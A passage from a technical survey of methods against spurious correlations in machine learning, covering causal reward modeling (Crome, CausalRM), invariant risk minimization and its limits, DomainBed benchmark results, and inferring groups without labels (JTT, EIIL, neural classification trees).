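Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. On difficult chat, the category where style is most likely to mislead, the result depended on the model. When Gemma 2 9B scored each response separately, Crome reached 65.8% and RRM 69.2%.

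Crome also ranked responses more accurately than RRM after changes that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But these changes lowered Crome's accuracy by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Much of Crome's advantage on altered text therefore comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered text, and less of it from being more invariant to the changes.

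Every version of Crome that included neutral pairs did better on average than a version with causal pairs alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making neutral pairs by paraphrasing a response, but a paraphrase can change the quality as well as the style. Using an unrelated question avoids this because it doesn't require rewriting anything.

### Separating the representation

CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, needs neither a list of spurious features nor new pairs. It splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts:

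1. The *causal* part, $z^c$, is the only input to the score. A penalty limits how much information it can carry.
2. The *non-causal* part, $z^{nc}$, is supposed to hold everything irrelevant. A second predictor tries to guess the human preference from it, and the network trains to make this guess fail.
3. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts together, so that the network can't simply discard information.

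This design doesn't identify causes. If longer responses usually win in the training data, length helps predict the preference, so training pushes it out of $z^{nc}$ and encourages the network to keep it in $z^c$. The information limit discourages weak predictors, but it doesn't separate strong spurious predictors from useful ones. Evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

CausalRM ranked responses correctly 85.6% of the time on mathematics problems from new datasets, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. On dialogue from new datasets, it ranked 62.3% correctly, compared with 60.7% for the best alternative. Language models trained with its scores solved 89.6% of the new mathematics problems, compared with 83.1% for those trained with an ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the best alternative.

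Yang and colleagues then added a cheerful opening phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. Compared with training and testing on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. The difference is large, although the design doesn't explain it, because the phrase strongly predicted preference during training. The phrase also expressed no agreement with a user's opinion, so the test covers reliance on a fixed phrase more than sycophancy in general.

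### Length is sometimes informative

Whether a reward model should ignore length depends on why one response is longer. Filler adds words without making a response more useful, but a complete derivation needs more words than one with a missing step. A developer can't change length independently of content the way a program can change an image's background. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to write a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response, and shortening the response would often remove useful content too.

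The direction of the length bias can also vary. The ordinary reward models that Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics gave lower scores to longer solutions. Deducting points for every extra word, a common remedy for padding, would have made this bias worse. Wang and colleagues' penalty applies to bias in either direction, because it compares the distributions of scores regardless of whether longer or shorter answers score higher.

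CausalRM's average score barely changed with length on the same mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. This is encouraging because the test included only preferred solutions, whose quality should vary less. If the test had mixed good and bad responses, equal average scores could have meant that the model had stopped rewarding completeness. A more direct test is to add filler to a response, which should not raise the score, and separately to delete a necessary step, which should lower it.

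## Using environment labels when the spurious feature is unknown

Consistency training and targeted augmentation only work once someone has identified the spurious feature. When nobody has, a record of which environment each example came from can still help, if the spurious feature predicts the label better in some environments than in others. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, unlike the link between cows and their shape. A developer who pools and shuffles the photographs loses this information.

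The methods in this section keep the environments separate and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Such features are safe to use if the relation also holds wherever the model will run, but the training data can't show whether it does.

### Invariant causal prediction

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with three variables. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

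$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Predicting $Y$ by least squares then gives these weights:

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on $X_1$, 0.909 on $X_2$ | 0.048 on $X_1$, 0.952 on $X_2$ |

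Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate of the three in training, with a mean squared error of 10 in the first environment, compared with less than 1 for the others. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, and its error can grow without limit if something other than $Y$ changes $X_2$ in a new environment.

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, applies this comparison to every subset of the input variables. For each subset, it fits a regression and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all environments. It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. Under the method's assumptions, these variables are very likely to be causes of the outcome. The method is conservative and may keep no variables, because two subsets that pass may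 have none in common. In Zuo and Wang's bicycle data, for example, it kept none of the four weather variables.

The search is impractical for images because twenty variables already have more than a million subsets, and a single pixel is not a meaningful cause. The method also rejects even the correct subset in the example above, because the errors of the regression on $X_1$ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

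### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) to apply the idea to neural networks. It learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input instead of selecting variables, and compares the best predictions in each environment instead of the distribution of errors. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ for a classifier that turns the representation into a prediction:

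$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the usual training loss. The constraint adds a second level of optimization because it requires $w$ to minimize the loss in every environment, given $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ contains the background, a classifier fitted to the first country would give grass less weight as evidence for a cow than one fitted to the second, so no single $w$ is best for both. A representation that contains nothing useful can satisfy the constraint, but its training loss is high.

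Checking the constraint exactly would mean refitting a classifier in each environment after every change to $\Phi$. The practical version, *IRMv1*, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

- $\Phi$ is now the whole network, and its output is the final score, or logit.
- $R^e(\Phi)$ is the ordinary loss in environment $e$.
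- $w$ is a single number that multiplies every logit. It stays fixed at 1 and serves only to define the gradient.
- The gradient measures how the loss in environment $e$ would change if the network became slightly more confident in all its predictions. It is zero when the overall level of confidence is right for that environment.
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### Colored MNIST

To show how IRM differs from ERM, Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, the task with red and green digits on which Huang and colleagues later tested DAIR. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but its accuracy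 varies between environments.

The penalty is easy to calculate for a model that uses only one of the two features. If it predicts with confidence $p$ and is right in a share $q$ of the images, the gradient is $a(p-q)$, where $a=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the size of its logit. A model that uses only colour does best with $p=0.85$, the average of 0.8 and 0.9:

| Model | Confidence | Loss, summed over environments | Gradients | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
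|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.85 | 0.845 | 0.087 and −0.087 | 0.015 |
| Shape only | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The colour model is slightly overconfident in one environment and slightly underconfident in the other, and only this small mismatch shows that it relies on colour. The shape model has the lower total only when $\lambda$ is above about 19. If the two environments were more alike, $\lambda$ would have to be even larger.

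A trained network gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered almost 90% of the accuracy that ERM lost by using colour, even though colour was not identified as spurious in training. But ordinary training on greyscale images scored 6 points higher, and its results varied much less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.4 points against 2.5). Removing colour is therefore the better option when it is known to be spurious.

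IRM also depends on how the environments differ. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of MNIST, in which each label came with two colours. The experiments used the original IRM code and divided the data into environments in two ways, one of which mixed each label's colours 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM either way, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colours, each colour would have indicated the same label in both environments. The relation between colour and label would then have looked stable, which would explain why IRM failed.

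### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments were enough to expose colour as spurious, but real images have many spurious features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while $d_e$ spurious features have averages that depend on the environment. They assumed unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more environments than spurious features ($E > d_e$), but otherwise its solution relies on the spurious features.

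A small example shows why. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let two spurious features $s_1$ and $s_2$ have variance 1 and these averages:

| Environment | Average of $s_1$ | Average of $s_2$ | Average of $s_1+s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
| Second training environment | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| New environment | $-2y$ | $-y$ | $-3y$ |

Each feature changes between the training environments, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both. The sum classifies 98.3% of the training examples correctly, while a useful feature with average $y$ and variance 1 would classify only 84.1% correctly. The training loss is therefore lower with the sum, and the constraint doesn't exclude it. In the new environment, the sum is right only 1.7% of the time. A third training environment in which both features averaged $2y$ would have solved the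 problem, because no weighted sum of the two would then have the same average in all three.

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, so by this count it is an easy case. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than environments.

Their result for nonlinear networks is worse. They constructed a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on data resembling the training environments, and like ERM's solution on nearly everything else. IRM's loss and penalty depend only on training data, so they are nearly the same for both predictors. But the constructed predictor's accuracy is close to zero in a new environment where the spurious correlations are reversed. The proof also covers several alternatives to IRM, such as penalizing differences in loss between environments. It shows that the IRM objective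 does little to rule out such a predictor, but not that training a real network would produce one.

### What the practical penalty misses

IRMv1 can also fail because its penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and $X_2$ for its colour, and both are $1$ or $-1$, as is the label. They let shape disagree with the label in 10% of cases. Colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The table shows the loss, which is half the squared error, for the exact solution of each objective:

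| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the constraint that IRMv1 approximates | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version did worse than ERM in the test environment, even though this example has only one spurious feature. This is because a zero gradient only means that scaling all the predictions together would not help. When colour and shape both indicate $1$, the practical version predicts 0.956, while the correct average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape indicates $1$ and colour $-1$, it predicts 0.294, while the correct averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Relying too much on colour makes the first prediction too high and the second too low, and the two errors cancel in the gradient.

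Kamath and colleagues prove that adding even infinitely many environments of this kind would not fix the problem. In this example, the problem affects only the model's confidence, because all three solutions give the same answers when rounded to $1$ or $-1$, and are right 90% of the time. With the percentages from the original Colored MNIST, the practical version does find the correct solution.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a repair. IRMv1 sets a separate condition in each environment, and the conditions can all hold without making the model behave alike across environments. Their method compares the environments directly. For an output $o$ and label $y$, it requires

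$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[o\,y] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[o\,y]$$

for every pair of training environments. In the two-bit example, let the prediction be $aX_1+bX_2$. The average of $oy$ is $0.8a+0.6b$ in the first environment and $0.8a+0.5b$ in the second. These are equal only if $b=0$, so the model has to ignore colour.

This is a weak form of the within-label constraint that Veitch and colleagues recommend when the label causes the input, and it assumes that label frequencies are the same in every environment. Huh and Baidya prove that it removes all the spurious features in linear problems, under milder conditions than IRMv1 requires. They also report nearly optimal results on image tasks where IRMv1 did much worse. But their proof needs more environments than spurious features. The earlier example has two spurious features and only two training environments. The average of $(s_1+s_2)\,y$ is 3 in both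 environments, so the misleading sum also satisfies the new constraint.

### Where IRM beats ERM

ERM may need no help if the relation between the whole input and the label is already the same everywhere. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the two methods in this situation, called *covariate shift*, and in two others:

| Source of the shift | With unlimited data | With limited data |
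|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift) | ERM and IRM reach the same predictor | No clear winner |
| A hidden factor affects both the label and the spurious feature | ERM stays biased, IRM approaches the best predictor | IRM has a guarantee, ERM does not |
| The label causes the spurious feature | The same | The same |

"Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization? A Sample Complexity Perspective" compares invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses environment labels, with standard training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) on four versions of Colored MNIST. In one version, the link between colour and label came from how images were selected for the dataset, and neither method was consistently better. In the other three, the link came from a hidden factor, from the label itself (as in the original Colored MNIST) or from both, and IRM did much better than ERM,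 however much data ERM had.

IRM's guarantee requires many examples and many environments. The number of examples in the bound grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so halving the distance to the best predictor takes 16 times as much data. If the data come from a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ variables, the proof also requires a number of environments that grows like $n^p$. With ten variables and degree 2, that is on the order of a hundred environments. These are upper limits, and a real problem may need fewer examples and environments.

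The difference between the kinds of shift may help explain IRM's disappointing results on photographs. The IRM paper notes that people usually label a picture by looking at it, so the same picture would get the same label in any environment. ERM then has a good chance of succeeding if it has enough varied data. IRM should matter more when the label comes from something other than the image, such as a biopsy used to label an X-ray.

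### DomainBed

Most image benchmarks for this problem use labels that people assigned by looking at the images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noticed that researchers had tested their methods with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, which made the reported gains hard to interpret. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets and nine methods. Two of the datasets are variants of MNIST with coloured or rotated digits. The others include PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and TerraIncognita, which has camera-trap images from different locations.

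In each run, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on one environment and trained on the others. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings for each test environment. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices and trained 45,900 networks in total. For the five datasets of ordinary images, they used ResNet-50 and standard augmentations such as cropping and changing colours.

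They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

1. **Validation data from the training environments.** The developer sets aside 20% of the images from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment will be similar.
2. **Leaving out one training environment at a time.** The developer trains a model without each environment in turn, measures its accuracy there, and picks the settings with the best average. The final model then trains on all of them. This assumes that the test environment is another draw from the same population of environments.
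3. **Validation data from the test environment.** This rule shows what a method could do with well-chosen settings. It is not a fair benchmark, since a real developer has no such data, so the study allowed only one check for each of the 20 settings and no early stopping.

The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets and, separately, on Colored MNIST:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine methods | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
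|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. The other methods included Group DRO, with environments as the groups, and four that match the distribution of internal features across environments. ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. On PACS, for example, ERM scored 85.7% and the best published result was 84.5%. They attribute this to the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from the same improvements.

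IRM's small lead under the third rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it beat ERM by 11.7 points. On the other six datasets, it averaged 1.8 points below ERM.

The first two rules hide IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST for different reasons. When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, a model that uses colour gets about 85% of the validation images from the training environments right, and a perfect shape model gets 75%, so the first rule rejects the model that would do better in the test. The second rule leaves too few environments for training. The dataset has three, so setting one aside for testing and leaving out another leaves only one, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

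Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. They don't claim that the invariance methods can never help. Each method assumes a particular kind of invariance, and no one can test that assumption before data from the new environment arrive. It is also unclear whether these datasets could reveal any benefit from invariance.

The results of Gao and colleagues on WILDS data were similar: most methods that used environment labels did no better than ordinary training.

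### Newer methods that beat ERM

Several methods from 2026 report larger gains on the DomainBed datasets. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, introduced RC-ALIGN. It pulls the representation of each example towards the average of the same class in other environments, and trains the network so that a step of learning on some environments also improves its accuracy on another. The table includes SWAD, a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and does not enforce invariance between environments:

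| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| RC-ALIGN | 87.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% | 52.6% | 73.0% |

IRM is still slightly behind ERM six years after the first DomainBed results. RC-ALIGN gains 4.1 points, but SWAD achieves three-quarters of that gain without alignment. A test on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, isolates the effect of alignment better. Adding only the alignment loss to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, and the full method reached 81.0%.

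Aligning every environment with every other can also remove useful information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a representation has to look the same within each class in every environment, adding environments can only reduce the information it retains about the label. For example, a feature that works well in photographs and paintings must be discarded if it doesn't work in sketches. Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to want more environments, since each one can expose more spurious features, but requiring the representation to match across all of them may also remove more useful features.

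Nguyen and colleagues observed this drawback on a version of MNIST with both rotations and colours. They divided a fixed number of training images among more and more environments. The accuracy of CORAL, a method that aligns all environments, rose to 72.0% and then fell to 69.4%. With the strongest alignment they tried, accuracy peaked at 67.7% and then fell to 59.8%.

Their own method, MESSI, uses a network with six small subnetworks, called *experts*, and a router that decides how much each contributes to a prediction. It aligns a class between two environments only to the extent that the same expert handles it in both. They compared several ways of training this network on PACS:

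| Training | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 89.1% |
| Alignment of all environments | 87.1% |
| Alignment of random classes and environments | 87.0% |
| Alignment chosen by the router | 89.0% |
| The same, with penalties that make the router decisive and spread the work evenly | 90.9% |

Aligning everything lowered accuracy by 2 points. Selective alignment avoided this loss but improved accuracy only after the researchers added the penalties on the router. MESSI's 4.7-point lead over ERM also comes partly from its pretrained network. ERM reached 86.2% with the same network but no experts, so the network accounts for 1.8 points of the lead and the experts for 2.9. The version of MESSI that produced these results took 12 times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50.

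Comparisons between papers need care because the baseline varies. Nguyen and colleagues list an accuracy of 83.8% for ERM with a ResNet-50 on PACS, while Yeom and colleagues list 85.5% and the first DomainBed study lists 85.7%. This spread of almost 2 points is as large as many of the differences between methods.

### Video, sound and other sensors

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, carried out a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and compared ERM with eight specialized methods, using validation data from the training environments to choose the settings. IRM was not among them. The method closest to the idea of this section is JAT, which trains a network so that a second network can't tell from its representation which environment an example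 came from. The table shows average accuracy in new environments, with a model trained on the test environment for comparison:

| Task | ERM | JAT | Best specialized method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens, from video and audio | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, from video and audio | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
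| Motor faults under different operating conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, audio and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That fits the second and fourth tasks, but not the 5-point gain on kitchens or the 8-point gain on motor faults. A stronger argument against the specialized methods is that their ranking changes with the task. MBCD was the best method on kitchens but did worse than ERM on motor faults, so a developer could not have relied on the kitchen results to choose a method for motors. JAT beat ERM on all four tasks, but by about a point or less on three of them.

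Using CLIP, a different pretrained model, made a larger difference on one task. With no training on the source environments, CLIP recognized 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, 20 points more than the best specialized method. It had been trained on a vast number of images in many styles, so its training data probably included cartoons. On the kitchen videos, where the actions are harder to tell apart, CLIP recognized 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM.

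## Inferring groups when nothing is labelled

Many datasets record neither the spurious feature nor the environment each example came from, but developers can still try to infer the groups. Most methods train a first model with ERM, guess the groups from its errors or from clusters in its outputs, and use that guess to train a second model. This works if the first model relies on the spurious feature, because it then misclassifies the examples where that feature is misleading, such as waterbirds on land.

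### Turning errors into groups

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, is the simplest version. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, summarize its steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Add extra copies of those examples to the training set, and train a new model on the result with ERM.

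JTT's first training run has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training image, leaving no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, birds on matching backgrounds outnumber those on mismatched backgrounds by 19 to 1, so 19 copies of each error would balance the backgrounds if the errors were exactly the mismatched birds. Developers usually choose the stopping time and the number of copies using a validation set with group labels, so JTT still needs some group labels.

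*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, reverses the IRM penalty. IRM starts with environments and looks for a model whose confidence is right in all of them. EIIL starts with a model and looks for environments in which its confidence is as wrong as possible:

1. Train a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. There are usually two environments.
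3. Adjust these probabilities to maximize the size of the gradient

$$\Big\lVert \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot f_{\text{ref}}(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\rVert$$

4. Train a new model on the inferred environments with Group DRO or an invariance penalty.

A reference model for Colored MNIST might use only colour and always predict with 85% confidence. A digit whose colour matches its label then contributes −0.26 to the gradient, because more confidence would lower its loss, while a mismatched digit contributes 1.47. These contributions cancel over the whole training set, so the largest gradient comes from putting all the matching digits in one environment and the mismatched ones in the other. This split gives a gradient of size 0.22, about five times the 0.043 from the dataset's two original environments.

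EIIL thus splits the data the same way as JTT here, into examples the model predicts correctly and examples it gets wrong. Colour predicts the label perfectly in one inferred environment and is always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. This makes it much easier for invariance training to reject colour.

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, combined EIIL's split with a different penalty. For each class $c$, let $P_c$ and $Q_c$ be its examples in the inferred majority and minority. The loss is

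$$L = L_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda\sum_c \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_c}[p(y\mid x)]\ \Big\|\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_c}[p(y\mid x)]\Big)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the model's prediction. The penalty is zero when the average prediction for a class is the same in both groups.

They inferred the groups after one pass through the data. On coloured digits, 97% of the assignments were correct, and accuracy on digits in another digit's usual colour rose from 38.7% to 98.5%. Photographic backgrounds were harder. On COCO-on-Places, which combines cut-out objects with scenes, only 80% of the assignments were correct:

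| Training | Usual backgrounds | Another class's backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.1% | 29.2% |
| Penalty with inferred groups | 75.0% | 36.3% |
| Penalty with true groups | 70.6% | 42.7% |

The inferred groups gave about half of the improvement that the true groups did.

### When the errors are the wrong examples

A first model rarely follows the spurious feature perfectly. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how this affects the guess. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the background matches the label, and $\epsilon$ the share in which the first model's prediction departs from the background. The share of minority examples among its errors is

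$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. The table applies the same reasoning to the Waterbirds training set and adds two less favourable cases. Each of the last four columns counts the errors of a hypothetical first model:

| Group | Training images | Follows the background exactly | Follows it 98% of the time | Follows it exactly, but 10% of labels are wrong | Recognizes birds, but misses the hardest 5% |
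|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 | 70 | 350 | 175 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 184 | 180 | 166 | 9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 55 | 50 | 3 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0 | 21 | 106 | 53 |
| Minority share of errors | | 100% | 72% | 32% | 5% |

When some labels are wrong, the first model's errors include 400 pictures labelled "waterbird" that have land backgrounds, and 350 of these pictures show landbirds. Training the second model on extra copies of them would teach it to label landbirds in a forest as waterbirds.

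An invariance penalty would also have trouble, because the bird itself looks like an unstable feature. The bird matches the recorded label in 99% of the pictures that the first model got right but only 32% of those it got wrong. Colored MNIST avoids this problem despite its 25% label noise, because its designers chose each digit's colour to match the noisy label.

The last column has as many errors as the first case, but only 12 come from the minority groups, which is no better than choosing images at random. The first model was already using the birds to classify the images, so its errors contain no information about the background.

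Joshi and colleagues observed a failure of this kind with digits on coloured backgrounds, after making the colour harder to learn by scattering the coloured pixels over a larger area. ERM reached 86.4% worst-group accuracy, and Group DRO, which used the true groups, reached 92.3%. JTT averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 44 points across runs. When JTT's first training stage ended, the network had not reliably learned the majority examples, so its errors were a poor way to identify the minority ones.

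### Why the data alone can't identify the spurious feature

However well a method infers groups, it still needs an assumption about which feature is spurious, as *ZIN: When and How to Learn Invariance Without Environment Partition?* (Lin et al., 2022) argues. Two different processes can generate exactly the same data, even though the feature that is safe to use in one is spurious in the other.

A small example has two features, shape and colour, each of which matches the label in 80% of the pooled data. In one process, shape matches 80% of the time everywhere, while colour matches 90% of the time in environment A and 70% in environment B. In the other process, the roles are reversed. If the two features are independent given the label, and the environments are equally large, the percentages are:

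| Process and environment | Both match | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable, A | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Shape is stable, B | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Colour is stable, A | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Colour is stable, B | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| Pooled data, either process | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

A developer with environment labels could easily tell the two processes apart. Without the labels, both processes produce identical data, so any algorithm will choose the same feature in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

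JTT treats whichever feature the first model learns as the spurious one. Suppose the first model uses colour, and the developer gives its errors five times the usual weight. In the reweighted data, colour matches the label only 44% of the time and shape still matches 80%, so the second model will rely on shape. If the first model uses shape instead, the same procedure produces a second model that relies on colour. JTT therefore makes the model worse whenever networks learn the useful feature first.

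### When guessed groups are good enough

Even if the first model relies on spurious features, its errors may not expose all of them. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that the guessed groups must meet. The derivation assumes that the useful and spurious features are independent given the label.

- **Falsity exposure:** if some function of the spurious features predicts the label, its relation to the label must differ between groups.
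- **Label balance:** the labels must occur in the same proportions in every group.

EIIL's split meets both conditions on Colored MNIST, but it can violate falsity exposure when there are two spurious features. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of pictures and a colour tint from the camera matches in 80%, independently of the background within each class. A model that uses both will follow the background when they conflict, so the pictures it gets wrong are those whose background doesn't match the label. The tint matches the label in 80% of these pictures and in 80% of the rest, so it looks stable across the two groups and invariance training keeps it.

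The label balance condition holds on Waterbirds if the first model follows the background exactly, because its errors and its correct predictions then both contain 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. The condition fails on the language task MNLI, where Chen and colleagues found 2.87 examples of one label for each example of another in one of EIIL's groups, and 0.17 in the other. If the content of a sentence pair favoured neither label, the first label would still be right 74% of the time in one group and 15% in the other, so even useful evidence relates to the label differently in each group.

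To fix this, they sort the examples by the first model's predicted probabilities and form groups within which those predictions no longer indicate the label. They then reweight each group to balance the labels. They report that this consistently beat EIIL on images and on natural language inference. Their proof that the method removes all spurious features assumes that the first model captures all of them.

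### How far guessed groups fall short of true ones

On the standard benchmarks, guessed groups now work nearly as well as true ones. Garg and colleagues built a classifier called a *neural classification tree* (NCT). After a first round of training, each class splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the model got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. Each branch then gets its own output layers, and the process can repeat. For a new image, the branch with the highest score determines the class. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including published results for earlier methods such as ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of what a trained model responds to.

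| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| NCT | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% |

NCT scores 3 to 6 points below Group DRO, and ExMap scores slightly above Group DRO on Waterbirds. Small differences mean little, because results for the same method vary between papers. For example, Joshi and colleagues cite a published figure of 78.7% for EIIL on Waterbirds but obtained 83.5% themselves.

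NCT's hard branches contain most of the minority examples but may still contain more majority than minority examples. The hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, while the easy one received 92% of the landbirds on land. Given the training set's proportions, the hard branch would contain 151 landbirds on water and could contain as many as 269 landbirds on land. The classifier doesn't need pure groups to do well, but mixed groups would make it harder for a developer to identify the spurious feature by inspecting the branches.

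The gap was much larger on a more difficult dataset. Joshi and colleagues assembled SpuCoAnimals from 42,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. It has two classes of bird, one mostly on land and the other mostly on water, and two classes of dog, one mostly indoors and the other mostly outdoors. About 5% of the photographs in each class have the less common background. Networks trained from scratch reached a worst-group accuracy of 9.5% with ERM, 11.8% with JTT and 12.9% with EIIL. SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training, reached 31.2%. Sampling the true groups equally gave 41.1%, or 49.1% with data augmentation.

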